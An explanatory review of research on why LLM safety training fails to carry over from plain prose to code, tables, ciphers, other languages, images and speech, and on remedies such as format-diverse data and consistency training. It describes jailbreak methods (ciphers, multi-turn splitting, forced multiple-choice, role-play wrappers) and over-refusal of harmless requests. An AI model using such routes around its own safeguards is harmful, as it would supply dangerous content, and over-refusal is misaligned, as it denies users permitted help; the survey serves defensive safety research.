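# Safety training that holds across code, structured data, languages, speech and images

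## What safety training covers and where it can fall short

Safety training is the later stage of a language model's development, in which the model learns to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A language model is a program that has learned from many examples to continue a text, and today's models can also read program code, spreadsheets, dozens of languages, recorded speech and photographs. As far as outsiders can tell, safety training still uses mostly ordinary written requests. A model may therefore decline a request written as an English sentence but answer the same request when it arrives as a table or a voice recording. How to close that gap has been an open research question since at least 2023.

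A *modality* is the kind of signal a model receives or produces, such as text, images, speech or other audio, or video. An *input format* is how content is written within a modality, such as prose, program code, a table, JSON (a common notation for structured data) or a multiple-choice question. *Equivalent inputs* ask for the same thing in different formats, languages or modalities. Researchers mostly measure safety by the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. This rate has to be weighed against *over-refusal*, which means declining harmless requests, because a model that declines everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

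### How a model learns to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of content over weeks or months, and it learns the patterns in them. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, which for safety means harmful requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning, developers reward some of the model's own replies and penalise others, which makes the rewarded kind more likely. When the rewards follow people's judgements of which replies are better, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

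Few companies publish what goes into these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data for its models source by source. The pretraining mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of it is web pages, but 13.6% is academic documents, 6.9% is program code and 2.6% is web pages of mathematics. It also includes 50 billion tokens of scientific papers in their original mark-up. Supervised fine-tuning for the smaller of the two reasoning models used 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642 (about 4%) came from three safety collections. In the next stage, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, the same three collections supplied 11,881 of the 200,000 prompts (about 6%).

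The share of safety examples in the fine-tuning mix matters less than whether they vary in format and language. Ettinger and colleagues included 4,981 examples with tables to teach data transformation, 98,597 in other languages for chat and basic multilingual ability, and about 669,000 coding examples to teach coding. The recipe lists no separate collection for teaching refusal inside a table or a program. Whether that is a fault depends on how broadly the model generalizes from its 89,642 safety examples. If it learned a general rule about harm, the rule would apply to tables as well, and nobody would need to write harmful tables.

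Developers can also add safety data before post-training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes a line of work that mixes it into pretraining, and reports that the resulting models stay safer under later fine-tuning than models with safety post-training alone. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds it between pretraining and post-training, and attack success rates on its models stayed low even after fine-tuning on general data without safety prompts. These results concern how well safety survives further training, not how many formats it covers.

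### Two ways for safety training to fail

The standard account of the problem comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed two failure modes.

Wei and colleagues call the first *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these aims can conflict. They trace the conflict to the training objective. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system on which GPT-4 built, learned from a reward for good replies, but its objective also included a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model and a term for continuing to predict pretraining text well. Under an objective like that, a model balances safety against the other aims, and for some requests the other aims outweigh it. This can happen even with plain English requests of a kind that safety training covers thoroughly.

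*Mismatched generalization* instead arises because pretraining data is larger and more varied than safety training data, so a model learns to handle kinds of input on which it was never trained to refuse. These inputs are *out-of-distribution* for safety training, meaning unlike the examples in it, but familiar from pretraining. The model understands the request and follows it because the input doesn't trigger a refusal.

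Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced, so the results are no guide to current systems. Given 32 plainly worded harmful requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 3% and Claude v1.3 to none, but each model answered at least one altered version of every request. Claude v1.3 refused every request in one family of altered prompts that Anthropic had apparently trained it against, but still answered others, which suggests that it had learned to recognize that family rather than the harm in the requests. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the explanation is indirect, because neither company had published its safety training data and outsiders could not check what it lacked.

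From this, Wei and colleagues drew a condition they call *safety-capability parity*: safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. They illustrate it with a filter built on a weaker model. If the main model can decode an encoding and the filter cannot, the filter cannot flag harmful text in that encoding. They doubted that larger models alone would bring about parity. Researchers who tested code inputs in 2024 similarly called for safety algorithms that match models' coding ability. Parity is a sensible goal but a loose specification, because sophistication has no unit of measurement and a developer cannot tell whether a model has parity by inspecting it.

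### Treating equivalent requests alike

Something closer to a test comes from Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. Take two sets of inputs, $X$ and $Y$, and a one-to-one link $M$ that pairs each $x$ in $X$ with a $y$ in $Y$. $X$ might hold requests in English and $Y$ their Welsh translations. The link is *structural* if the two members of every pair are semantically equivalent, and for that two conditions must hold:

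- The inputs convey the same core meaning. A researcher can establish this by specifying a reasonable transformation, such as translation, or by measuring how similar the inputs' numerical representations are.
- They are equally harmful: $I(x) = I(y)$, where $I$ sorts inputs into safe and unsafe.

A system is *M-link safe* if a safe response to any input in one set guarantees a safe response to its partner in the other. Let $S(x)$ be 1 if the system responds safely to $x$ and 0 otherwise. Because the guarantee holds in both directions, the condition is equivalent to $S(x) = S(y)$ for every linked pair. A safety mechanism solves the problem for a class of links, such as all translations or all changes of modality, if it makes the system M-link safe for every link in the class.

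This definition requires only that a model behave the same way in both formats, so even undesirable models can satisfy it. A model that answers every harmful request in both formats is M-link safe, because it has no safe response to carry over, and so is a model that refuses every request. Link safety is useful only if the model already behaves well in at least one format. If a model responds safely to 97% of harmful requests in English prose, link safety extends to tables both those safe responses and the unsafe responses to the other 3%.

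The condition also applies to each pair of requests, and similar averages can hide many pairs that fail it. Broomfield and colleagues compared requests made in a single message with the same requests spread over several turns. Across all models, the attack success rates were close, at 21.0% and 24.1%. But of the requests that got a harmful answer from Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% succeeded only over several turns, 8.3% only in a single message, and half both ways.

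Broomfield and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the goal. The strong version requires that a safe response to one input guarantee safe responses to all equivalent inputs. Current systems are far from achieving this, and the weak version is meant to isolate a part of the problem on which people can make progress. It covers only failures that meet four criteria: the inputs are equivalent in meaning, a person can explain in simple terms what changed between them, the failure appears in more than one model, and it appears across many harmful requests without tailoring to each. A system could satisfy the weak version and still fail in ways that no other model does.

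### What full coverage takes

Safety training properly covers a format only if the model understands input in that format, recognises any harm in it, responds suitably in words and actions, and still answers harmless requests. A low attack success rate doesn't establish all of this, because a model that can't read tables, or refuses every request containing one, would also have a low rate on tables.

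*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its safety training with GPT-5. Earlier training taught the model to comply with some prompts and refuse others, whereas the newer method judges the reply. During reinforcement learning, each reply to a safety-related prompt receives a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $r = h \cdot s$. A plainly unsafe reply gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but empty one gets little. The model does best by answering in full where the policy allows it, giving only general guidance where the details would be dangerous, and otherwise declining and offering an alternative.

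They made the change because OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered a technical question in full when the wording left the purpose open, but refused when the wording hinted at a bad purpose, though both versions asked for the same information. This comes close to a failure of link safety, even though both versions were in plain English.

A model's response can include actions as well as text. Many systems now work as agents, which pursue goals with tools such as web browsers and computer interfaces. They act through *tool calls*, structured commands that direct software to do something, such as query a database or send a message. A written refusal does not prevent harm if the model also sends the message in the same turn.

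Broomfield and colleagues gave several models 90 harmless requests in two unusual image formats, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of the time. It seems to have reacted to the format rather than the content. They suspect that this happens most with inputs that are more common in safety training than in pretraining, because the model has seen the format mainly alongside harmful requests. If so, adding an exotic format to the safety data can teach a model to refuse requests in that format without teaching it to judge whether they are harmful.

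### Why poor comprehension can pass for safety

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 harmful requests in the form of tables. The model refuses 60, answers 25, and misunderstands 15, giving irrelevant replies. The attack success rate is 25%. But the tester can't tell whether the model would have refused the 15 requests if it had understood them. Of the 85 requests it did understand, it answered 25, or about 29%.

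Suppose the developer releases a new version that understands all 100 tables and refuses the same proportion. It will answer about 29 of them, so the attack success rate will rise from 25% to 29% with no change in how the model handles harmful requests. The gap between the two rates is larger for a model that understands fewer tables. If a model understands 20 and answers 6, its attack success rate is only 6%, but its rate among the requests it understood is 30%.

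In experiments from 2023, Wei and colleagues labelled an outcome "unclear" when the model did not understand the request or its reply was off topic. On one text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave harmful answers to 3% of the 32 requests and GPT-4 to 34%, but 91% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outcomes were unclear and none of GPT-4's were. Without the unclear cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer in three and GPT-4 gave 11 in 32. Three cases are far too few to establish whether GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer or the two models were equally willing to give harmful answers.

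Many studies use only two outcomes. Broomfield and colleagues have a language model grade each reply $R_i$ to a harmful request $Q_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and then compute

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \lceil S(Q_i, R_i) \rceil$$

where $S$ now stands for the grade, $D$ is the set of requests, and the brackets round any grade above zero up to 1. A zero can mean that the model refused or that it failed to decode the input. In their data, requests in Welsh and Tamil that included images had an attack success rate of 8.58%, against 22.35% for the English equivalents. One might conclude that the models were safer in Welsh and Tamil. Broomfield and colleagues also checked comprehension, and found that models properly understood only 2.83% of the instructions written in those languages inside images, compared with 44.82% of the ones in text. (The success rate exceeds the comprehension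 rate, so the two counts evidently rest on different criteria, and dividing one by the other would be meaningless.)

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, a benchmark for models that take in sound, images and text together, build the correction into the measure itself. Their conditional attack success rate is

$$\text{C-ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{harmful and understood}}}{N_{\text{understood}}}$$

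and they compute a conditional refusal rate in the same way, which for the 100 tables would be 60/85, or about 71%. To decide what a model has understood, they put a separate, harmless question to it about each input, asking it to describe what it perceives. Five other language models then vote on whether the description matches the original, and a person settles the votes that split three to two.

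The separate question is needed because a refusal does not prove understanding. The figure of 85 assumes that the model understood all 60 tables it refused. If it refused ten of them only because they looked strange, the understood total falls to 75 and the rate rises to a third. Even with a good check, the corrected rate may not hold for the remaining inputs once the model learns to read them, because the ones it already understands are probably easier. A model might also decline to describe a picture that it understood, and the check would then wrongly drop that case.

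### Refusing an instruction and withholding a text

Users sometimes ask a model only to convert a text, by translating it, decrypting it or laying it out as a table. A model can convert a harmful request without carrying it out. A moderator who needs to understand a threatening message, for example, has good reason to ask for an English translation. But if the text is a working set of dangerous instructions, an accurate conversion gives the user those instructions in usable form.

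Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, call these cases *instruction refusal*, which is rejecting harmful instructions in disguised form, and *generation safety*, which is suppressing harmful text in the output. They enciphered harmless passages, harmful instructions, and replies to harmful instructions, then asked five models only to decrypt them. Each text has exactly one correct decryption, so a drop in accuracy from harmless to harmful texts can measure how much a model holds back. Maskey and colleagues want a small drop on harmful instructions, where holding back counts as over-refusal, and a large drop on harmful replies.

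The share of texts that each model decrypted exactly, averaged over four simple ciphers, was as follows.

| Model | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71% | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 19% | 18% |
| Mistral Large | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet held back more on the instructions (25 points) than on the replies (20 points), the reverse of what Maskey and colleagues recommend. GPT-4o barely held back on either. Maskey and colleagues credit GPT-4o mini with the preferable pattern, but its drops were 17 points on instructions and 18 on replies, and with 400 texts in each harmful group, a one-point difference is about four texts. The bottom two rows provide almost no evidence about safety, since Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro could hardly decrypt anything. One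 of the four ciphers was unreadable to every model, and its near-zero scores shrink every average. Over the other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted 94.7% of harmless texts, 61.0% of harmful instructions and 68.3% of harmful replies, so its real drops were closer to 34 and 26 points.

The distinction is sounder than the measurements. The harmful passages differ from the harmless ones in length and style, so part of each drop may reflect the difficulty of the text rather than the model's restraint. Maskey and colleagues note that the harmful replies are short opening lines in which an assistant agrees to help, without the dangerous detail that would follow. Decrypting such a line does little harm, so it's hard to say the model should have refused. A fair test of generation safety would need to use texts that are dangerous in themselves and score the model on what its output contains, whatever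 the task is called.

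## The case for adding every format to the training data

If safety training fails on tables because it included no tables with harmful content, the obvious remedy is to add some, and to do the same for images, speech and every other format the model understands. This takes no new training method and no theory of how refusals work inside a model. Developers already write safety examples in prose, and they would only have to make them in other formats too.

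Some of the best evidence for adding every format to the training data comes from work on images. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) built VLGuard, a safety dataset of images paired with text, and compared it with text-only safety data. They fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that reads images and text, on each dataset separately, adding the same 5,000 ordinary examples each time. The attack success rates were as follows.

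| Safety data | Harmful requests in plain text | Harmful requests about harmless images | Harmful images | Harmful requests written inside images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.45% | 87.46% | 72.62% | 90.40% |
| Text only | 0.00% | 85.13% | 56.57% | 87.00% |
| VLGuard | 0.00% | 0.90% | 0.23% | 0.00% |

Training on the text-only data stopped the model from giving harmful answers to plain text but did little when a prompt included an image. Zong and colleagues also trained a version on 500 images that included no privacy examples, and it still refused every harmful privacy image in the test. So the model generalized across kinds of harm within images, but hardly at all from text to images. If that holds widely, a developer can cover a new format with a modest sample of harms in that format.

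VLGuard's training set is also small, with 2,000 images and about 3,000 pairs of requests and answers. It made up only 0.3% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data when Zong and colleagues mixed it in. Training a finished model on it took less than an hour on two graphics processors.

### Making the examples

Developers can convert existing requests into many formats. A program can lay out a harmful request as a table or a multiple-choice question, and speech software can read it aloud. The meaning stays the same, so nobody has to judge again whether the request is harmful. The developer then pairs each harmful request with a refusal or a safe alternative, and each harmless one with an ordinary answer.

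Images take more work because the harm may be in the picture, the text or the combination. For VLGuard, Zong and colleagues took 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless images from existing collections, which included hateful memes and bad advertisements, and used a version of GPT-4 that reads images to write the text. Each harmful image got one request and an answer explaining what was wrong with the image. Each harmless image got one harmless request and one harmful one, so the model could not learn whether to refuse from those images alone.

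In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) automated the process on a larger scale. Their dataset has 100,788 samples, each with an image, a question, a better answer and a worse one. They searched a public image collection with keywords for 53 kinds of harm, had Google's Gemini write three questions or statements about each image, and gathered answers from 12 models. GPT-4V then picked the better of two answers, judging each pair in both orders. The labels are rough, since a safety classifier rated 11.7% of the preferred answers unsafe.

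Training LLaVA on SPA-VL cut its average attack success rate on a separate image benchmark from 20.54% to 0.6% or less, depending on the training method, and helpfulness improved as the amount of data grew. With one of the methods, the rate was 18.75% after training on 1,000 samples and 2.53% after training on 10,000. At about 10,000 samples, a mix of the three question types worked better than any single type. VLGuard's results came from far fewer examples, but its training method and most of its tests were different, so the amount of data a format needs is not settled.

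### Multiple-choice questions with no safe option

Researchers have also run a small trial of the remedy on a text format, multiple-choice questions. Models often answer these when they tutor students, fill in forms or moderate content. In *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and translated them into English. Each asked how to do something harmful and offered four harmful answers, with no option to decline. They wrote seven versions of each question, from an open question to ones that demanded a choice and then further explanation, and gave them all to 14 models. GPT-4o graded each reply under three differently worded sets of instructions, and three of the researchers settled disagreements. A reply counted as harmful if it favoured or justified a harmful option, or helped in some other way, but not if it gave only a letter.

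In Chinese, GPT-4o's attack success rate rose from 1.0% on open questions to 31.0% on multiple-choice questions, and DeepSeek V3.2's rose from 0% to 72.3%. In English, the models' highest rates ranged from 4.3% for GPT-5 to 99.7% for Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues also used a stricter measure that counted only replies with usable steps or details. By that measure, the average rate across all models was about 5% on open questions in both languages, but on multiple-choice questions it reached 53.4% in Chinese and 51.7% in English. For many models, attacks succeeded somewhat less often when the question also demanded a procedure, perhaps because such demands look more like the requests in ordinary safety training.

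Even the models that did best on these questions did badly on a set that other models wrote in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4's highest rate rose from 5.7% on the human-written questions to 99.7% on those written by GPT-5, and GPT-5's highest rate rose from 1.7% to 82.7%. The model-written questions may be subtler or more borderline, so the format probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Chen and colleagues looked for the cause by making several changes. Removing the four options cut GPT-4o's rate in Chinese from 31.0% to 8.7%, so the options seem to matter. When they replaced the harmful options with harmless ones, four models gave seriously harmful answers at most 2% of the time. That control is less informative than it looks, because a model that picks a harmless option has little harmful content to explain. They also added a fifth option, to refuse, which gave these results in English:

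| Model | No safe option | Refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |

Anyone who designs a form can add such an option, but Llama 3.1 8B chose it only 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues retrained this model in a pilot experiment. They first fine-tuned it on harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals, but it began to refuse harmless ones too. They then used 210 harmful questions with refusals and 210 harmless questions, all in the same format. The attack success rate on 60 new harmful questions fell from 65.0% to 0%. The model refused none of 60 new harmless questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%.

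The pilot is encouraging but provides limited evidence. No failures in 60 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%, and Chen and colleagues tested the retrained model only on the format they had trained it on. They also don't report how much the model over-refused in the first attempt.

### Learning the format instead of the harm

The failed first attempt is the more instructive half of the pilot. Suppose that every multiple-choice question in the safety data is harmful and gets a refusal. Two rules then fit the data equally well: refuse harmful requests, and refuse multiple-choice questions. Nothing in the training favours the rule about harm, and the one about format is easier to learn because a model can spot the format without working out what the question asks. In symbols, harmful-only data gives

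$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{format}) = 1,$$

whereas 210 harmful and 210 harmless examples bring it down to $210/420 = 1/2$. The format then no longer settles the answer, and the model has to use the content. The attack success rate can't reveal which rule a model has learned, since it would be 0% under either.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found the same mechanism in ordinary prose. They had GPT-4o make harmful training requests harmless while keeping as much of the wording as possible. A version of Llama 3 that rarely refused requests turned down 3.63% of the rewritten ones before training on the harmful originals alone, and 100% afterward. It had learned to associate refusal with everything in the examples, including the harmless parts.

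Harmless examples therefore have to resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 generic harmless examples with 248 that they made from the cleaned-up requests. After safety training with the generic set, the Llama model refused 95.75% of school maths problems and 99.1% of questions about SQL, a database language. With the 248 matched examples, it refused 0.99% and 5.4%. But the attack success rate on three benchmarks rose from at most 1.4% to between 2% and 8%, and the model still refused more than half the harmless requests on two other benchmarks.

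VLGuard includes harmless requests about images but still leaves such a shortcut open. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that some opening words appeared mostly in its harmless requests and others mostly or only in its harmful ones. Eight LLaVA models trained on VLGuard all had attack success rates below 2%, but trivial rewording, with three tries per request, raised the rates to between 42% and 69%. When harmless requests were reworded to open like harmful ones, the models refused between 76% and 95% of them. The models had learned to judge requests partly by how they began. Harmful and harmless examples should therefore share vocabulary, length and style as well as format.

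### How far image training reaches

VLGuard contains mostly images or requests that are harmful in themselves. A harder case is a harmless question and a harmless picture that together point to something dangerous. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions that were safe to answer with one picture and unsafe with another. VLGuard training raised Qwen2-VL-7B's rate of proper responses from 4.98% to 62.07% in the unsafe situations, but lowered it from 99.23% to 64.37% in the safe ones.

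Ding and colleagues attribute the gain to refusing pictures in general. When they paired the safe questions with a blank white image, the trained Qwen model refused 42.15% of them, compared with 17.62% when there was no image. For a second model, InternVL2.5-8B, the figures were 48.65% and 37.95%. This is the same over-refusal as in the multiple-choice pilot, attached to a whole modality. It isn't quite the full story, though. A model that ignored the pictures would have accuracies on safe and unsafe situations that sum to 100%. The Qwen model's sum rose from about 104% to 126%, so training did teach it to distinguish some of the situations. (Ding and colleagues' own remedy is to train on answers that reason about the images.)

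Better data would pair nearly identical examples, one safe and one unsafe. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,600 image-and-text pairs of this sort for testing in *VSCBench*. They found that some methods corrected both under- and over-refusal but made the models less useful. Such pairs are also hard to build well. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examines HoliSafe, an image-and-text safety benchmark on which seven of 14 models distinguished safe from unsafe cases better from the text alone than with the picture. Training on data like that would do little to teach a model to use the image.

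### The number of formats

The main objection is that the list of possible formats is endless. "Code" alone covers many programming languages, and models are safer in some than in others. People can also invent new notations that a capable model will learn from a short description. *StructTransform* (Yoosuf, Ali and colleagues, 2025) concluded that safety training on one data syntax did not carry over to another, though it inferred this from how existing models behaved, not from a training experiment.

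Each format also needs examples in every language and modality. Ten formats in 20 languages, each typed, spoken or shown in an image, make 600 combinations. With 420 examples for each, as in the multiple-choice pilot, the total is 252,000, nearly three times the safety data in Olmo 3's fine-tuning mix. With 3,000 for each, as in VLGuard, the total is 1.8 million, nearly as many as in the whole mix. Some combinations could be left out because few people would use them, such as tables read aloud, but the list would still be long and need constant additions.

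This arithmetic holds only if each combination needs its own data, which may be too pessimistic. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a guard model (a separate model that checks inputs or outputs) whose safety training used only text. It beat the models it was compared with in six of seven settings on image-and-text safety tests, whereas text-only data failed on LLaVA. One possible reason for the difference is that a guard model only has to label content, while a chat model also has to act on that judgement by refusing. The SEA-Guard models may also have started out better at understanding images.

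Defenders of the remedy can also reply that the training data doesn't need to cover every format. Most people use a handful of formats, such as prose, common programming languages, tables, photographs and speech, and a developer can see from usage which ones matter. Covering those would protect most ordinary use. This reply is convincing for accidental harm but much weaker for deliberate misuse, since someone trying to get around the safety training needs only one format that the developer left out.

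### Refusals that later training weakens

Even good coverage may not last, because developers and users often train a finished model further. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three open models that understand speech, using data from four harmless audio datasets, and then tested them on harmful requests read aloud by speech software. Before fine-tuning, attacks on their main benchmark succeeded 4.62% of the time against Kimi-Audio, 7.69% against Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.19% against Qwen2.5-Omni.

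Kimi-Audio's rate rose to 87.12% after training on the quarter of one dataset whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests, although every recording was harmless. Training on a random quarter raised it only to 5.38%, and training on a random three quarters raised it to 32.69%. The 87.12% is the extreme case. On a second benchmark, the same fine-tuning raised Kimi-Audio's rate from 14.16% to 26.30%. On the main benchmark, the other two models reached about 32% and 38% after training on other selections from that dataset.

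Roh and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned to refuse from text, with no audio safety data to reinforce refusal for speech. Fine-tuning left the audio encoder (the part that turns sound into numbers) unchanged, so the damage had to arise in the language model behind it. The researchers computed a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal state on requests it refused and on requests it answered. In two of the models, activity along this direction fell in the late layers after audio fine-tuning. They conclude that the models still recognized harm but had stopped acting on it.

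An unchanged encoder doesn't prove that the language model still recognizes harm. The original Qwen2.5-Omni also answered only one of the 520 harmful requests, so its refusal direction is based on a single harmful answer. But a written instruction to refuse harmful requests brought the rates of harmful answers on the main benchmark close to zero, which suggests that the model kept much of its ability to recognize harm.

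Training on text can have this effect too. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on a selected set of recordings raised its rate to 20.19%, while transcripts of the same recordings lowered it to 2.12%. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was higher after training on text (16.35%) than on audio (9.42%). Choosing the recordings least similar to harmful requests kept Audio Flamingo 3 below its starting rate, but Qwen2.5-Omni still got worse in most conditions. All three models use audio encoders from the same family, and one speech program produced all the harmful requests, so other systems may behave differently.

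Roh and colleagues did not try adding spoken safety examples to the fine-tuning data, but the image work suggests this could help. Llama 2 answered none of a set of harmful text requests. MiniGPT-v2, a model built by training Llama 2 further on images and text, answered 19.04% of them. When Zong and colleagues mixed VLGuard into that further training, the rate returned to zero.

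## The case for training a model to respond the same way in every format

A program can easily turn a harmful request into a table, but someone still has to supply a good response to it, and a new one whenever the developer's policy changes. *Consistency training* uses the model's own responses, so nobody has to write a correct answer for each format. The developer records the model's response to a request in plain prose, then trains the model to respond the same way when the request comes in a different form.

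Training a model to respond the same way in every format addresses a common kind of failure. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports tests of five models on 370 requests. The share of requests that got an unsafe response in at least one of five surface forms was 1.3 to 2.2 times the share that got one in plain form. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests got a safe response in plain form but an unsafe one in another form. Repeating the plain prompt never changed the verdict, so random variation doesn't explain the difference. A model that always responded as it does to the plain prompt would not have these extra failures.

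### Matching the response or the activations

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to train a model to respond consistently. Both are meant to reduce sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that surround a harmful request with other text to get the model to answer it).

*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), which James Chua and colleagues had developed against sycophancy, works on the output:

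1. Give the model a plain prompt $x$ and record its response $y$.
2. Make a changed version of the prompt, $x'$.
3. Fine-tune the model to give the response $y$ to $x'$.

The training minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x')$ for the probability that the model gives the response $y$ to $x'$. The sum runs over the tokens of the response, where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The loss is zero if the model gives $y$ with probability 1.

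*Activation consistency training* (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, works on the activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads a prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}\left[\left\lVert h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x') - h_{\theta_0,\ell,t}(x)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

The symbol $h_{\theta,\ell,t}(x')$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$ when the model reads $x'$. The plain-prompt activations come from the model with parameters $\theta_0$, the values before training, so they are a fixed target. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\ell,t}$ averages over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Irpan and colleagues first tried matching all positions, but training was unstable.

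Suppose the plain prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answers "Canberra". The changed prompt opens with the user's opinion that the capital is Sydney, and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4 and "Sydney" 0.6. The BCT loss is $-\ln 0.4 \approx 0.92$, and it falls to about 0.05 once training raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.95.

A model with one layer and two activations at the last token can illustrate ACT. If the activations are $(2, 1)$ for the plain prompt and $(0.5, 3)$ for the changed one, the loss is $1.5^2 + 2^2 = 6.25$. If training moves the second pair to $(1.8, 1.2)$, the loss drops to 0.08. ACT never uses the word "Canberra" and instead relies on similar internal states leading to similar answers.

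Irpan and colleagues checked that assumption before training anything. They gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, a prompt containing a user's wrong opinion. As the model read it, they replaced its activations with those from the same prompt without the opinion. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%.

### How well the two methods defended

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from a public collection and changed them by asking for role-play, adding text before or after the request, or hiding it in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the original request and answered the changed one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The tests included changes of the kinds found in the training data as well as new kinds.

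The table gives attack success rates on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, and the share of harmless requests that models answered when those requests resembled harmful ones in style.

| Model | Attacks: untrained | Attacks: ACT | Attacks: BCT | Harmless answered: untrained | Harmless answered: ACT | Harmless answered: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 16.9% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
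| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 72.4% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 52.2% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 95.2% | 73.1% |

BCT defended better than ACT on every model, but ACT barely changed how often the models answered harmless requests. The one notable exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from answering 89.5% of a second set of harmless requests to 81.4%, a drop of only seven requests out of 86.

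BCT defended Gemini but made it less helpful, since the model refused about a quarter of the harmless requests in the table. The requests in both sets look harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Irpan and colleagues had also trained only on refusals, with no harmless examples, and some milder settings reduced helpfulness less. The same problem arose in the multiple-choice pilot, and they expect the same remedy to work here.

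It's less clear that the model's own responses are better targets than responses from another source. Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned the newer models on responses from the previous generation. On Gemma 3 4B, this cut the attack success rate to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT had the lower attack success rate (2.9% versus 11.2%), but the model trained on older responses answered more of the harmless requests (87.5% versus 73.1%). The better argument for fresh responses is that a developer that changes its policy can regenerate the targets instead of rewriting them. Fresh responses also left the models between 0.5 and 1.6 points more accurate on a test of general knowledge.

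A later result is a reason not to rely on BCT's headline numbers. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, also trained Gemma 3 27B with BCT on jailbreaks and tested it on ClearHarm. The attack success rate was 49% before training and 51% after, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76.4% to 11.0%. The two teams evidently used different tests, since the untrained model's rates also differ, and Gautam and colleagues trained small added adapters instead of the model's own parameters. Either difference might explain part of the gap.

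### Correcting the model's own attempts

BCT records each target response once and has the model copy it, so the model may learn the wording of particular refusals. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, have the model write its own response to the changed prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain prompt, then scores that response token by token:

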